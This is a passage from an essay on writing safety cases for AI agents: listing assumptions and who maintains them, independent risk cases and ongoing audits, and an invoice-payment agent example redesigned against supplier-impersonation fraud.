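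But leaving an assumption out of the document doesn't make $E$ any larger. The invoice agent depends on a phone call to the supplier whether or not anyone has written that down. If nobody has, the company discovers the dependence only after it has lost money. Shapiro observed that Microsoft was unlikely to let customers examine its code, but he could criticise the certificate effectively because the NSA had publicly stated which users and attackers it had in mind. A critic has much less to work with in the IEC's definition, which is a single phrase. AgentKernel's list of assumptions and exclusions takes up most of a page, so the length of a list is a poor guide to how much it excludes.

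That reply addresses hidden assumptions but not unfair ones. A developer can openly assume away the attacker customers are worried about, and many customers will read only the headline. One remedy is to have someone else describe the attacker, as nuclear regulators do, and compare that description with the developer's assumptions. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a risk case for evaluators to consider alongside the developer's safety case, and they compare this process to putting the AI on trial. They also recommend that auditors keep checking after release and revoke the certificate if the original argument no longer holds. The Tiered Cybersecurity Analysis for reactors goes further and starts by assuming that the attacker controls every computer.

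The developer should also treat an assumption as false if the person named in the "who maintains it" column won't accept responsibility for it. If the head of finance says that her staff can't phone every supplier, the developer has to change the design, perhaps by making the payment program send a warning to the supplier's old address and wait three days before it pays a new account. The new design assumes that the criminal can't read the supplier's mail. That assumption also needs a row in the table and somebody at the supplier to maintain it.
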